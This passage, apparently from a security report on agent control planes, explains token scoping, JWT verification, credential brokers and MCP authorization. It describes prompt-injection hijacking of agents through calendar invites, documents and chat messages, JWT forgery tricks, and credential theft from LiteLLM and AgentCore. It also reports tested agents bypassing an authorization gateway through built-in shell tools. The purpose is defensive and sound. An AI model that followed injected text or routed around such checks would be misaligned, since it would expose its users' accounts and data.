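The scan has to come from another machine, because every loopback port looks open from inside the host. For a cloud installation, it should come from the internet and include any public address that the installation created. Such a scan would have found Mage AI's load balancer and PraisonAI's older server. The scan misses announcements sent over UDP, so the project has to check for those separately. For example, OpenClaw's optional discovery feature uses UDP to broadcast the gateway's presence to the local network,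 and its fullest mode reveals a file path that contains the owner's username.

The second test sends an unauthenticated request to every route. The list of routes should come from the running program, since developers may have forgotten to document the same routes they forgot to protect:

```
for each route and method in the program's routing table:
    if it is on the reviewed list of public routes:
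        continue
    send a request with no credential, then one with a wrong credential
    require a 401 or 403 response to both
```

An error such as "missing field" also counts as a failure, because the program examined the request before it checked the caller. Some requests could delete data or start agents, so the installation has to be disposable and hold no real tool credentials.

The project should repeat the second test with a false `X-Forwarded-For` header and with unexpected and malformed `Host` headers. It should also run the test once for each option that is supposed to turn authentication on. With PraisonAI's `--api-key`, the first request would have revealed that authentication was still off.

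## What should an agent's token allow, and how should it be checked?

A control plane that requires a token on every route also needs limits on what each token permits. An agent that only looks up free time on a calendar might hold a token with administrator rights. Anyone who copies that token gains those rights, and anyone who can steer the agent with text hidden in a meeting invitation gains much the same power.

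### A token for one calendar and ten minutes

Suppose Priya asks her assistant when she is free on Thursday. The assistant passes the question to a scheduling agent, which needs to read her work calendar and nothing else. The control plane could give the scheduler this JWT, shown before encoding and without its signature:

```
header:
{ "alg": "PS256", "kid": "2026-12-a" }

claims:
{ "iss":   "https://control.example.com",
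  "sub":   "user-priya",
  "act":   { "sub": "agent-scheduler" },
  "aud":   "https://calendar.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "calendar:read:priya-work",
  "iat":   1796634000,
  "exp":   1796634600,
  "jti":   "c41f0e9a-72d5-4b1c-9e07-5a3d8f6b2e10" }
```

The header names the key and the signing method, here a kind of RSA signature. The *issuer* (`iss`) is the control plane that signed the token. The *subject* (`sub`) is the user whose rights the agent is using, and the *acting agent* (`act`) is the program using them. If the token named only Priya, nobody reading the calendar's log could tell her actions from her agent's.

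The *audience* (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token, and the *scope* is what the agent may do there. The two times count seconds from the start of 1970, so this token lasts from 9:00 to 9:10 UTC on December 7, 2026. The *unique identifier* (`jti`) lets an administrator revoke only this token and an investigator find every request that used it.

The end of the scope, which limits the agent to one calendar, is the easiest part to lose. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes how restrictions disappear between systems. A policy that allows sending one summary to Alice becomes a credential that allows sending mail, and then only a check that the token is valid. If the calendar service's only read permission covers every calendar in the account, the control plane has to enforce the limit itself by checking which calendar each request names before attaching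 the tool credential.

### Checking the token in order

Until the verifier has checked the signature, the whole token is just text from an unknown sender. The calendar server could check it like this:

```
function verify(token, request):
    header, claims = decode(token)                  # not trusted yet
    key = TRUSTED_KEYS[claims.iss, header.kid]      # refuse if not listed
    require header.alg == key.algorithm
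    require signature_is_valid(token, key)
    require claims.aud == MY_ADDRESS
    require now < claims.exp
    require claims.jti is not revoked
    require the sender holds the agent's own key    # proof of possession
    require claims.scope covers this action on this calendar
    require current policy lets this user and agent do it
```

If a token is missing a field, the check on that field should fail. A verifier that skips the expiry check when a token has no expiry would accept that token forever.

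| Check | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Issuer and key | An attacker signs a token with their own key and names themselves as the issuer |
| Algorithm | The sender chooses how the verifier checks the token |
| Signature | Anyone can write a token for any user |
| Audience | A token for the calendar also works at the mail system |
| Expiry | A token in last year's log still works |
| Revocation | A canceled token works until it expires |
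| Agent's own key | Anyone who copies the token can use it |
| Scope | A token for reading events can delete them |
| Current policy | The token keeps working for ten minutes after Priya loses access to the calendar |

The algorithm check is needed because some JWT libraries used to follow whatever method the token's header named. A sender could name "none", which the JWT standards define for tokens with no signature, and bypass signature verification. A sender could also switch a verifier from a public-key method to HMAC. The verifier would then use the public key as its HMAC secret, and since the public key isn't secret, anyone could forge a valid token. Tying each key to one algorithm in the verifier's own settings prevents both attacks.

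The verifier has to read the issuer's name before it can check the signature, but only to look that name up in a fixed list. It should never fetch a key from an address found in the token. After the signature check, the order of the remaining checks mostly affects how much work the verifier does. Expiry comes first because comparing two times takes less work than looking up a revocation. Verifiers often allow for small clock errors, and a tolerance of 30 seconds makes a ten-minute token last 5% longer.

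### The first twenty characters

Caching can defeat all of these checks. In CVE-2026-35030, the flaw mentioned earlier, LiteLLM's cache identified each token by only its first 20 characters. In a JWT, those characters encode 15 bytes, and a common header begins with the 15 bytes `{"alg":"RS256",`, which only name the signing method. All users of an identity provider that issues such tokens therefore shared the same cache key.

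Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* reports that an attacker could forge a token that matched another user's entry in LiteLLM's cache and inherit that user's session. LiteLLM must therefore have used the cached result before checking that the token was genuine. OSV's *CVE-2026-35030* (2026) rates the severity at 9.4 out of 10.

Dholakia and Jaffer, who run LiteLLM, stress that JWT authentication is off by default and that no customer of its hosted service had turned it on. The default was safer, so the operators at risk were those who had connected LiteLLM to a company login system, probably the more careful group. LiteLLM now identifies each cache entry by a hash of the whole token, but a cache must also drop an entry when its token expires or an administrator revokes it.

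The same security update fixed a related mistake with passwords. LiteLLM stored them as hashes, but its login route accepted a stored hash in place of the password. Several routes also returned the hashes to any logged-in user, who could then log in as someone else. Control planes that keep a record of their tokens should store them as hashes too, and should always hash what the caller sends before comparing it with the stored hash.

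### OpenClaw's all-or-nothing token

The token that OpenClaw's wizard generates keeps strangers out, but its permissions can't be narrowed. OpenClaw warns that anyone who presents it on the HTTP interface gets full operator permissions, including administration, approvals and pairing new devices. A caller can send a header to request fewer permissions, but the header has no effect when used with this shared token.

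| | The example token | OpenClaw's shared token |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights it gives | Priya's, through one agent | The operator's |
| What it permits | Reading one calendar | Full control of the gateway |
| How long it works | Ten minutes | Until someone replaces it |
| Who can use it | The scheduler, if the server checks its key | Anyone who has it |

This is a reasonable default for a personal assistant with one owner, who has all of these rights anyway. It becomes a problem when the owner gives the token to a script or a second agent that only needs to ask the model a question, because that caller gets the same rights. OpenClaw tells operators not to share the token with callers they don't trust, and to run a separate gateway for each group that needs to be kept apart.

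When a trusted proxy logs users in, a request can include a header listing permissions, which narrows what the request may do. If the header is missing, OpenClaw grants the full default set. A new system should instead give no permissions to a request that lists none. An established system can't easily switch, because older clients that never sent the header would stop working.

### Shared secrets and key pairs

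If the control plane signs tokens with HMAC, every service that can check a token can also make one. Suppose a control plane issues tokens for ten tool services, and each of the eleven systems independently has a 1% chance of a break-in this year. With one shared secret, an intruder in any of the eleven can make tokens for all ten services. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10.5%. With a key pair, only the control plane has the private key, so the chance that an intruder can make tokens falls to 1%. The real gap is probably wider, because a hastily written calendar connector is easier to break into than the control plane.

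A shared secret is fine when the control plane is the only verifier, because nobody else needs a copy. A control plane can also use a different secret for each tool service. An intruder in the calendar server could then mint tokens only for that server, which they already control. But someone has to deliver and replace each secret safely.

A public key doesn't have to be secret, but it needs protection from tampering. An attacker who can replace it in a verifier's settings can sign tokens with their own private key, and the verifier will accept them. Even so, a key pair is the better default whenever a second service checks tokens.

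### Making a stolen token useless

A valid signature shows who made a token but doesn't show who is presenting it. *Proof of possession* adds that check by giving the agent its own key pair. The control plane puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token. With each request, the agent uses its private key, which it never sends, to sign a proof that it is the token's holder.

In the OAuth version, called DPoP (RFC 9449), the agent signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce this statement. But the statement doesn't cover the body of the request, and calls to every tool on an MCP server usually go to the same address. For a short time, a thief who copies a whole request could therefore reuse its statement for a different tool call. The verifier should remember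 the unique numbers and refuse repeats. This stops a thief who copies a request that has already arrived, but not one who intercepts it on the way, so the connection also needs encryption.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* proposes an alternative in which the verifier sends a random string for the agent to sign. This doesn't depend on clocks, but each check takes an extra exchange of messages, and the agent needs an address where verifiers can reach it. An agent on a laptop behind a home router usually has no such address, so DPoP suits it better.

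Neither method helps while an attacker controls the agent, because the agent will sign whatever the attacker wants. It then matters that the attacker can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The capability-token proposal keeps keys in a *credential wallet*, a separate process that signs requests but never reveals the key to the language model, so a prompt hidden in a calendar event can't make the model disclose it. The wallet should also give the same error message for every refusal, or an attacker could work out its rules by trying different requests.

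A browser with the shared token must still pair with OpenClaw's gateway, and its device key never crosses the network when it does. But if the connection is unencrypted, someone on the same network can read the shared token, which is enough by itself to use the HTTP interface.

### What the MCP rules require

The latest revision of the MCP specification went live on July 28, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and WorkOS (2026) described it as current in September. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a server with no authentication can still comply with the specification.

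If a server supports authorization, the client must name that server in a field called `resource`, both when it asks for the user's approval and when it collects the token. The server must refuse any token that the login service did not issue specifically for it.

A server also must not pass a client's token to another service. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a calendar server that needs to call a mail system has to get a separate token from the mail system's login service. If it forwarded Priya's token instead, the mail system would have to accept a token with the calendar server's name in it, and any server that received a token from Priya's agents could use it to read her mail.

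LiteLLM's MCP endpoint forwards OAuth tokens to the servers behind it, which seems to conflict with this rule. The client connects to the gateway as if it were an MCP server, and the gateway can read and copy every token it forwards, so the rule seems to apply even if the gateway is only relaying tokens meant for those servers.

The audience check depends on the login service. Clients must send the `resource` field even if the login service ignores it. If it does, the token may not name an audience, and the MCP server must confirm some other way that the token is meant for it, or refuse the token. A developer whose login works but whose tokens are refused will be tempted to drop the check. WorkOS, which sells login services, reports that many implementations still omit both the field and the check, although the field has been mandatory since June 2025.

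The changes since November 2025 mostly protect the client. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* notes that one MCP client often talks to many servers, each of which may have its own login service. A malicious login service could trick the client into sending it a login code from a legitimate one. The change list from Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to compare the issuer named in a login response with the issuer they expected. The client still proceeds if the response names no issuer and the login service hasn't announced that it includes one, so the check fails open with older login services. A later revision should make the name mandatory.

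Clients must also register again when a server changes its login service, instead of reusing the old credentials. The revision deprecates dynamic client registration but keeps it for compatibility. That feature was behind the most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

The rules for scope are weaker than the rules for audience. If a server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, the client requests every permission on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, but a server that lists everything it can do will give every new client all of those permissions.

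When a token lacks a permission, the server returns a 403 error identifying the missing permission, and the client requests a new token that adds it to the old ones. This spares the user repeated approvals, but the permissions accumulate. An agent that moved one meeting in the morning still has a token that afternoon that lets it change the calendar. Starting a new authorization for each task avoids this. The specification also allows an agent acting on its own behalf to give up instead of requesting more permissions, which is a better default when nobody is there to judge the request.

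### Handing work to another agent

Priya's assistant has its own token, which for an hour lets it read and change her calendar and send mail. The simplest way to involve the scheduler would be to give it that token, but then it could also send mail.

OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) avoids this. The assistant sends the control plane its own token and a token that identifies the scheduler, and requests a new token with a narrower scope and a single audience. The control plane returns the ten-minute calendar token. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the control plane has to enforce that.

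Tallam gives a rule for how much authority the result should have. If *C*₀ is the set of actions open to the user, and *C*₁ to *C*ₙ are the sets granted to each agent in turn, the last agent may do only what is in all of them:

*C*₀ ∩ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ

Permissions that have expired don't count, so the new token can't outlast the one it came from.

| | Read calendar | Change calendar | Send mail | Book rooms |
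|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scheduler | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scheduler, working for the assistant | Yes | No | No | No |

The scheduler may book rooms for other people, but not in this chain, because the assistant doesn't have that right and so can't pass it on. Without this rule, the assistant could get such a room booked by asking an agent with more rights. Security researchers call an agent misused this way a *confused deputy*.

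A secure default would give an agent with no policy no permissions. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, however, an absent policy adds no restrictions, so if someone deletes the scheduler's policy by mistake, the scheduler gets all of the assistant's permissions. Rajagopalan and Rao proved that combining policies never widens an agent's rights, and the proof still holds in this case because it only compares policies that exist.

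The control plane also needs a definition of each permission, because the text alone doesn't establish that `calendar:read:priya-work` is narrower than `calendar:read`, and each new tool adds its own permission names. The control plane should treat any permission it doesn't recognize as broader and refuse to delegate it.

Intersection doesn't work for anything that agents can use up, such as money. In the capability-token proposal, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a $5,000 budget, and Atlas allots $1,500 of it to a flight agent. If Atlas gave the same amount to four other agents, each token would be narrower than Atlas's own, but together the five agents could spend $7,500. Wei and Xiong make the same point about two agents that may each make one purchase. The control plane has to keep a single balance and deduct each amount atomically before the purchase goes ahead, so that two agents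 can't reserve the same dollars.

Atlas's sub-agents also start with tokens that let them hold a seat but not pay for it. After the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes those tokens and issues new ones that allow payment of the exact prices. If the user revokes Atlas's own grant, services that check the whole chain refuse every agent below Atlas.

### The whole chain or only the last agent

If the assistant asked for the scheduler's token, the control plane can record both agents by nesting one inside the other:

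```
"act": { "sub": "agent-scheduler",
         "act": { "sub": "agent-assistant" } }
```

RFC 8693 permits this but requires services to base access decisions only on the user and the current agent, with earlier agents listed for information only. This keeps access rules simple, and the service may not need more information if the control plane narrowed the scope correctly at each exchange.

Tallam disagrees, arguing that a system that keeps only the most recent caller discards the information it needs to judge whether the chain confers the authority. Suppose a company wants to block payments that start with an agent that reads mail from strangers. Without the chain, the payment agent's token looks the same whether the request came from the finance team's assistant or from the agent that reads the public inbox.

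Sending the full chain also has drawbacks. A hotel that receives it learns which other agents are planning the trip, and the capability-token proposal favors keeping that from individual services. The chain can also get too big. A list of names that the control plane signs once adds only a few dozen bytes per agent, but if every agent signs its own link, each link adds a signature, and signatures will soon get larger. ML-DSA, the US standard for signatures designed to resist quantum computers, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes at its middle strength, compared with 64 for common elliptic-curve signatures. Each ML-DSA signature takes 4,412 characters in a JWT, so two links would exceed the 8 KB that common web servers allow in one header by default.

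Much of this dispute depends on whether all parties trust the same issuer. Within one company, the control plane can record the whole chain, apply rules like the one about payments when it issues the token, and send most services only the last agent's name. Agents from different companies have no common issuer, so a service has to check a signed chain itself. The capability-token proposal addresses this case.

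Nobody has yet compared these designs in real use. Tallam's reference implementation narrowed authority correctly in every trial and made decisions in under ten microseconds, but Tallam leaves testing with working agents to later research. Wei and Xiong specify their model but don't measure it in operation either.

### Replacing keys and algorithms

Changing signing algorithms became more urgent on December 2, 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its instructions include making an inventory of public-key algorithms, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

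Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, but says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Both companies had planned to change their own systems several years from now, but have moved the change up to the first half of 2027.

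Outsiders disagree about which algorithms are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might be adequate for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the choices Valsorda reads as a warning already appeared in older NSA guidance.

Two common JWT signing methods, ES256 and EdDSA with the curve Ed25519, use 256-bit curves. If Valsorda is right, an attacker might be able to derive a control plane's private key from its public key, and then mint tokens for anyone. The replacement, ML-DSA, may also need replacing. Otto reports that Anthropic had published a method that slightly weakens the mathematics behind it but doesn't break it in practice. Hurst therefore stresses the ability to change algorithms again without an outage.

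The verifier described above ties each key to an algorithm, so changing the algorithm works the same way as changing a key:

1. Add the new public key and its algorithm to every verifier's list.
2. When every verifier has it, sign new tokens only with the new key.
3. When the last old token has expired, remove the old key from every verifier.
4. Send each verifier a token signed with the old key and confirm that it refuses.

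The token for the last step needs an expiry date in the future, or the verifier may refuse it for the wrong reason.

With ten-minute tokens, the third step comes about ten minutes after the second, but with PraisonAI's 30-day tokens it would come a month later. Until then, verifiers still accept the old algorithm, so an attacker who can break it can forge tokens. Rejecting tokens that are signed with the old key and dated after the switch doesn't help, because the attacker chooses the date.

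The control plane can keep a hash of every token it issues with the old signing key. During the changeover to a new key, verifiers can then reject forged tokens by accepting an old-key token only if its hash is on that list. This adds a lookup to each request, which is acceptable for a short changeover. If attackers are already forging tokens and no such list exists, the operator should remove the old key at once and have every agent fetch a new token, even though this stops work for a few minutes.

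A control plane can also sign each token with both algorithms during the change. This helps only if verifiers require both signatures. If they accept either one, an attacker needs to break only the weaker algorithm.

The agents' own keys need replacing too, because proof of possession fails if a thief can compute an agent's private key. Agents that generate a key each time they start will get a new kind of key after a software update. Devices that keep their keys take more work. For example, OpenClaw's browser interface uses Ed25519, so if that curve proves weak, every paired browser will need a new key and the gateway must stop accepting the old ones.

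## Where should the tool credentials be kept?

A narrowly scoped, short-lived token limits what an agent can request from its control plane, but most outside services accept only their own credentials, which also have to be stored. The usual places to keep them are the agent's environment, the control plane's database, a separate vault, and a credential broker.

In the earlier example, an agent reads financial documents and emails a summary. If one of the documents contains hidden instructions that take over the agent, what the attacker gets depends mostly on where the credentials are kept.

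| Where the credentials are | What a hijacked agent yields | What a stolen control plane database yields | What a compromised control plane yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's environment | Copies of all that agent's credentials | No tool credentials | No stored credentials, but a way to instruct every agent to use or reveal its own |
| Control plane's database | Use of the tools its token covers | Every credential, if the thief also has the encryption key | Every credential |
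| Vault that the control plane reads | Use of the tools its token covers | References to the secrets | Every secret the control plane may read |
| Separate broker | Use of the actions the broker permits | At most a few short-lived credentials | Any action the broker can be persuaded to approve |

Putting credentials in the agent's environment, as variables or a configuration file, takes the least work. Any command the agent runs can usually read them, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can copy them and use them from anywhere until someone replaces them. Revoking the agent's own token doesn't prevent this, because a tool such as the mail system never checks that token.

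If the control plane keeps the credentials in its database and gives each agent only a token, an attacker who takes over an agent can't copy the password of a connected mail account, and can use the account only until an administrator revokes the token. Encryption protects a stolen database only if the key is stored elsewhere. If a nightly backup contains both the database and the key file, anyone who steals the backup can decrypt the credentials.

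A vault is a separate service that stores secrets, checks who is asking for one, and logs each read. An intruder in the control plane can still read every secret the control plane is allowed to read, but the log shows which ones they took, so the operator knows what to replace. Some operators let agents read the vault directly, but a hijacked agent can then copy the secrets, just as it could if they were stored in its own environment.

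A credential broker either uses a credential on the agent's behalf or issues a short-lived one. A control plane that attaches credentials from its own database is a simple broker, so the last row of the table is for a broker that runs as a separate service and makes its own checks.

It is safer for the broker to use the credential than to give it to the agent. If the broker gives the agent a cloud credential that lasts 15 minutes, an attacker as fast as the AI agent that attacked Amazon's decoy could take about 110 actions with it, and the broker would see none of them. Many smaller services offer only fixed keys, which can't expire after 15 minutes, so the broker has to keep those from the agent.

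For a home installation with one owner, most people won't set up a vault or separate broker. A sensible default is to keep the credentials in an encrypted database, with its key in the operating system's secret store, and to use a control plane that never gives the credentials to the agent.

### Placeholders in aiAuthZ

A broker can let an agent name a credential without ever seeing it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that works this way and runs on a different machine from the agent. The agent's call to a mail system might look like this:

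```
tool:        send_mail
recipient:   lee@example.com
credential:  secret:finance-mail
```

The last line is a placeholder. The gateway replaces it with the real password only after it approves the call:

1. The user signs each message with a personal key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time, and a *nonce*, a random value that works only once.
2. The gateway checks the signature and refuses a message with a used nonce or a timestamp more than five minutes off. It records a valid message as the session's active one.
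3. The agent sends its tool call with the active message's ID, so the gateway knows which user the agent is working for.
4. The gateway checks that the user's role permits the tool, that arguments such as the recipient or file path follow the rules, and that the call is within the rate limit.
5. If the call passes, the gateway inserts the credential and forwards the call.

A document that claims the chief financial officer's authority gains no rights by doing so, because the gateway checks only who signed the last message. But if hidden text hijacks the agent while it is working for the real user, the attacker has that user's rights. Kodathala acknowledges that only the argument rules and rate limits then limit what the attacker can do. In the finance example, the attacker could still email documents to anyone on the permitted list.

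A placeholder system also needs to control where the secret can go. The gateway should insert a credential only in the field where the tool expects it, and only in requests to that tool's address. If it replaced placeholders anywhere in a call, a hijacked agent could write one in the body of an email and the gateway would fill in the password.

By default, aiAuthZ only returns a decision to allow or deny a tool call, and the agent's own software then makes the call. An optional component that forwards calls is needed to insert credentials. An operator who keeps the defaults would therefore presumably still have credentials on the agent's machine.

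### One certificate for one action in SEB

The Sovereign Execution Broker (SEB), designed for agents that change cloud infrastructure, ties each credential to a single approved action (He and Yu, 2026). In the paper's example, an agent proposes to open port 443 on a firewall to a company's internal network. A separate approval service, the Sovereign Assurance Boundary (SAB), checks the proposal against company policy and signs a certificate.

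The certificate contains the *contract*, *C*, which specifies the operation, the target, the parameters and any limits. It also records the target's state at the time of approval, its own validity period, the policy version, a revocation number and a nonce.

The agent sends SEB its request with the certificate. SEB creates a credential only if the following predicate, *V*, is true:

```
V = Φsig ∧ Φmatch ∧ Φtime ∧ Φpolicy ∧ Φrev ∧ Φdrift ∧ Φreplay
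    ∧ Scopeable(C, Platform)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single false term blocks the action.

| Term | What must be true | What SEB does otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Φsig | SAB's signature on the certificate is valid | Refuses |
| Φmatch | The request has the certificate's ID and nonce, and its operation, target and parameters fit *C* | Refuses |
| Φtime | The certificate is within its validity period | Refuses |
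| Φpolicy | The policy version has not changed since approval | Refuses, or sends the proposal back to SAB |
| Φrev | The revocation number has not changed since approval | Refuses |
| Φdrift | The target has not changed too much since approval | Refuses, or sends the proposal back to SAB |
| Φreplay | Nobody has used this certificate ID and nonce before | Refuses |
| Scopeable | The platform, or a compulsory proxy in front of it, can enforce every limit in *C* | Refuses |

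The revocation number is one counter for the whole system. An administrator who advances it cancels every certificate issued before that moment. This is quick and needs no list of revoked certificates, but canceling one dangerous certificate also sends every other pending action back for approval.

The drift check compares the target's state at approval, *E*, with its state now, *S*:

Distance(Project(*E*), Project(*S*)) ≤ ε

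Project picks out the facts that matter for this action, and ε is how much change the policy allows. If someone has shut down the part of the network that the firewall rule was for, SEB refuses to open the port. He and Yu also tried the strictest setting, ε = 0, in a simulation where other programs were changing the same resources, and SEB refused 4.2% of requests. Some of those refusals were probably unnecessary, because the simulated changes included edits to descriptions and tags.

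Scopeable is needed because cloud permissions are often too coarse. For example, AWS may be able to limit a credential to changing one firewall, but not to opening only port 443 on it. In that case, a proxy that SEB controls can read the request and check the port. If neither AWS nor a proxy can enforce the limit, SEB doesn't create the credential.

When every term is true, SEB creates the credential, makes the change itself, and signs a record of the result. AWS doesn't issue credentials of this kind for less than 15 minutes. He and Yu say their Kubernetes credentials last 60 seconds, which is hard to explain because the standard Kubernetes interface rejects requests for credentials that last less than ten minutes.

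### When SEB can't finish a check

At its high-assurance levels, SEB refuses a change if it can't complete a check. If it can't reach the revocation service, it assumes the certificate is no longer valid, and it also refuses if the cloud platform doesn't return the target's current state. SEB fetches the revocation number every five seconds and relies on each result for only five seconds, so even a ten-second outage will stop some changes.

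SEB needs a separate rule for crashes because it may stop halfway through a change. It records the nonce as used before it creates a credential, and the database accepts each pair of certificate ID and nonce only once. Two copies of the same request therefore can't both succeed, even if they arrive together. After a crash, SEB counts the certificate as used unless it can prove that the change never started. The agent then has to get a new approval, which takes longer but avoids making the same change twice.

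SEB doesn't check whether an approved action is wise, so it will carry out a harmful proposal if SAB approves it. SEB also controls only changes. Agents keep their read access, so a hijacked agent could still leak whatever it can read.

### What the tests measured

He and Yu ran three copies of SEB on Amazon's cloud. They timed 5,000 requests for each setup, one at a time, after 100 warm-up runs.

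| | Kubernetes change | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time without SEB | 12.5 ms | 85.0 ms |
| Typical time added by SEB | 28.2 ms | 136.9 ms |
| Of which, checking the target's state | 12.1 ms | 85.3 ms |
| Of which, creating the credential | 12.1 ms | 46.7 ms |
| Time added in the slowest 1% of requests | 47.1 ms or more | 284.1 ms or more |
| Highest rate, in a separate test | 820 requests a second | 240 requests a second |

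Elsewhere, the paper puts the added time for AWS at 195 ms and the time to create an AWS credential at 105.2 ms. Both differ from the paper's other figures by about 58 ms, so it probably mixes results from two rounds of measurement. Either added time is small for a firewall change, especially if a language model has just spent several seconds planning it. The limit of 240 requests a second could matter more to a large company, because it results from AWS rejecting credential requests above a certain rate.

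For the fault tests, He and Yu ran 1,000 cases in each of nine scenarios, including requests without a valid certificate, reused nonces, requests that didn't match their certificates, and an unreachable revocation service. SEB blocked all 9,000 cases, though when the revocation service was unreachable, it began refusing requests only after its five-second cache expired. He and Yu also crashed SEB 50 times. In the 25 crashes before SEB contacted the cloud platform, no changes took place. In the other 25, SEB determined afterward what had happened and didn't repeat any changes.

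The network failures and database crashes happened in a simulated test setup, not on the live cloud system. If the 1,000 cases in a scenario were nearly identical, they provide little more evidence than a few dozen would. The tests confirm that the code follows its rules, but an attacker would look for a case the rules don't cover.

Kodathala tested attacks instead of faults. In each of eight scenarios, someone other than the owner tried to get the agent to misuse a tool. Fifteen language models each ran every scenario five times. Fourteen models attempted at least one dangerous call, and aiAuthZ denied every attempt. Kodathala points out that the denials were guaranteed because the policy allowed only the owner to use those tools.

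A banking test was more informative because it also measured the gateway's effect on ordinary tasks. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the attacker wanted. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%.

Kodathala reports that each aiAuthZ decision took at most 0.03 ms, thousands of times less than the delay SEB adds to an AWS change, but the two figures cover different work. The SEB figure includes querying the cloud platform and creating a credential. The aiAuthZ figure excludes the network trip to the gateway. It is supposed to include two database writes, but 0.03 ms is so short that it probably covers only the policy check. Kodathala did not test the credential broker separately, and there is no evidence of what aiAuthZ does when its database or nonce store fails.

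### Closing every other route to the tool

Both designs work only if the agent has no other way to reach the tool. In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs that still had their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

He and Yu prove that an agent can't change the infrastructure without a valid certificate, but they assume that the cloud platform accepts changes only from SEB and that no agent has a lasting credential for making them. None of their nine fault scenarios tests these assumptions, because every request went to the broker or its proxy. The proof wouldn't apply if even one access key that allows such changes were left on an agent's machine.

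In AWS, He and Yu enforce the assumption with organization-wide rules that block risky changes by anyone except SEB and the temporary sessions it creates. Agents' own roles only let them read information and submit proposals. In Kubernetes, agents' accounts have no permission to create, change or delete protected resources, and an admission webhook rejects any change that doesn't match a certificate in SEB's records.

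Kodathala offers three measures, from weakest to strongest. A checking tool reads the agent's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. A locked-down network lets the agent connect out only through the gateway and blocks access to the host's files. The credential broker removes the secrets from the agent's machine, so a tool that gets around the gateway has nothing to log in with. The broker doesn't protect anything that needs no credential, such as local files or a public website that accepts uploads, so the network restriction is still worth having.

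Moving a credential into a broker doesn't remove the copies left behind in old configuration files, backups and command histories. The operator has to replace the credential at the outside service after the move, and give the new one only to the broker. A short test can then confirm that the old routes are closed:

```
for each tool, from the agent's machine:
    call the tool directly with no credential           # must fail
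    call it with every credential used before the move  # must fail
    make a permitted call through the broker            # must succeed
```

### The case against putting everything in one place

A broker is a more valuable target for attackers than any single agent. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat product owned by the software company Salesloft, to export data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers said that more than 700 organizations might be affected. The attack didn't depend on a mistake by any of these customers, because Drift held the tokens that connected it to all of their Salesforce accounts. The attackers also searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys that could give them access to more systems.

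A control plane can also expose credentials that nobody stored in it. Cloud machines can get temporary credentials from a *metadata service*, an internal address that provides them to programs on the machine. The Hacker News reports that LiteLLM lets an administrator create a route that forwards requests to any address, including the metadata service. Wiz used such a route to read the cloud credentials of the machine running LiteLLM. A newer version of the metadata service requires special headers to prevent such misuse, but LiteLLM let Wiz add them.

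This kind of attack requires administrator access, and nobody has reported a real one. But the 294 gateways that accepted the example master key gave anyone that access. There is no fix for the issue Wiz found, because LiteLLM considers administrators trusted. The master key may protect an operator's whole cloud account, even if the operator thinks it protects only a few model accounts.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's managed service for running agents, had the same problem. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, research by the security company BeyondTrust showed that an attacker could exploit the function that installs Python packages in AgentCore's code sandbox. A specially written package name let the attacker run commands there and read the sandbox's temporary AWS credentials. The attack required a vulnerable version of the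 software, a package name that the attacker could influence, and a sandbox to which the customer had attached an AWS role.

AWS needed two attempts to fix the function. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) explains that the original check blocked a list of dangerous characters but missed one. The first repair checked the name's format but was too loose about one part of it. Version 1.18.1 also quotes each name, so the system treats it as text and never as a command. AWS (2026) tells customers who can't upgrade not to give the function any input from a model or an untrusted source.

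The attacker's code never escaped the sandbox and didn't need to, because the credentials were inside it. Short-lived credentials don't help much here, because code that stays in the sandbox can usually request new ones when the old ones expire.

Zenity Labs published a worse case ten days after BeyondTrust. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one chat message to a public AgentCore agent was enough to get that agent's AWS credentials. The default role was so broad that the credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including private conversations and stored API keys. AWS made the credentials harder to obtain in February and, according to Zenity, narrowed the default role sometime between June and the end of September. AWS doesn't consider the issue a vulnerability.

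Whether these cases outweigh the benefits of a broker depends on how likely each kind of break-in is. Suppose a company has *n* agents with *k* different credentials each, and an attacker has a chance *p* of hijacking any one agent this year and a chance *q* of taking over the broker. The company loses *pnk* credentials on average if the agents hold their own, and *qnk* if the broker holds them. The broker is therefore better on average whenever *q* is smaller than *p*, however many agents there are.

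With 20 agents, 10 credentials each, *p* = 5% and *q* = 1%, a broker cuts the average loss from 10 credentials to 2. But the company then loses either nothing or all 200 at once, which could stop its work for days. If a control plane has a published master key, *q* is close to 100%, so moving credentials into it is worse than leaving them with the agents.

### Limiting what a break-in yields

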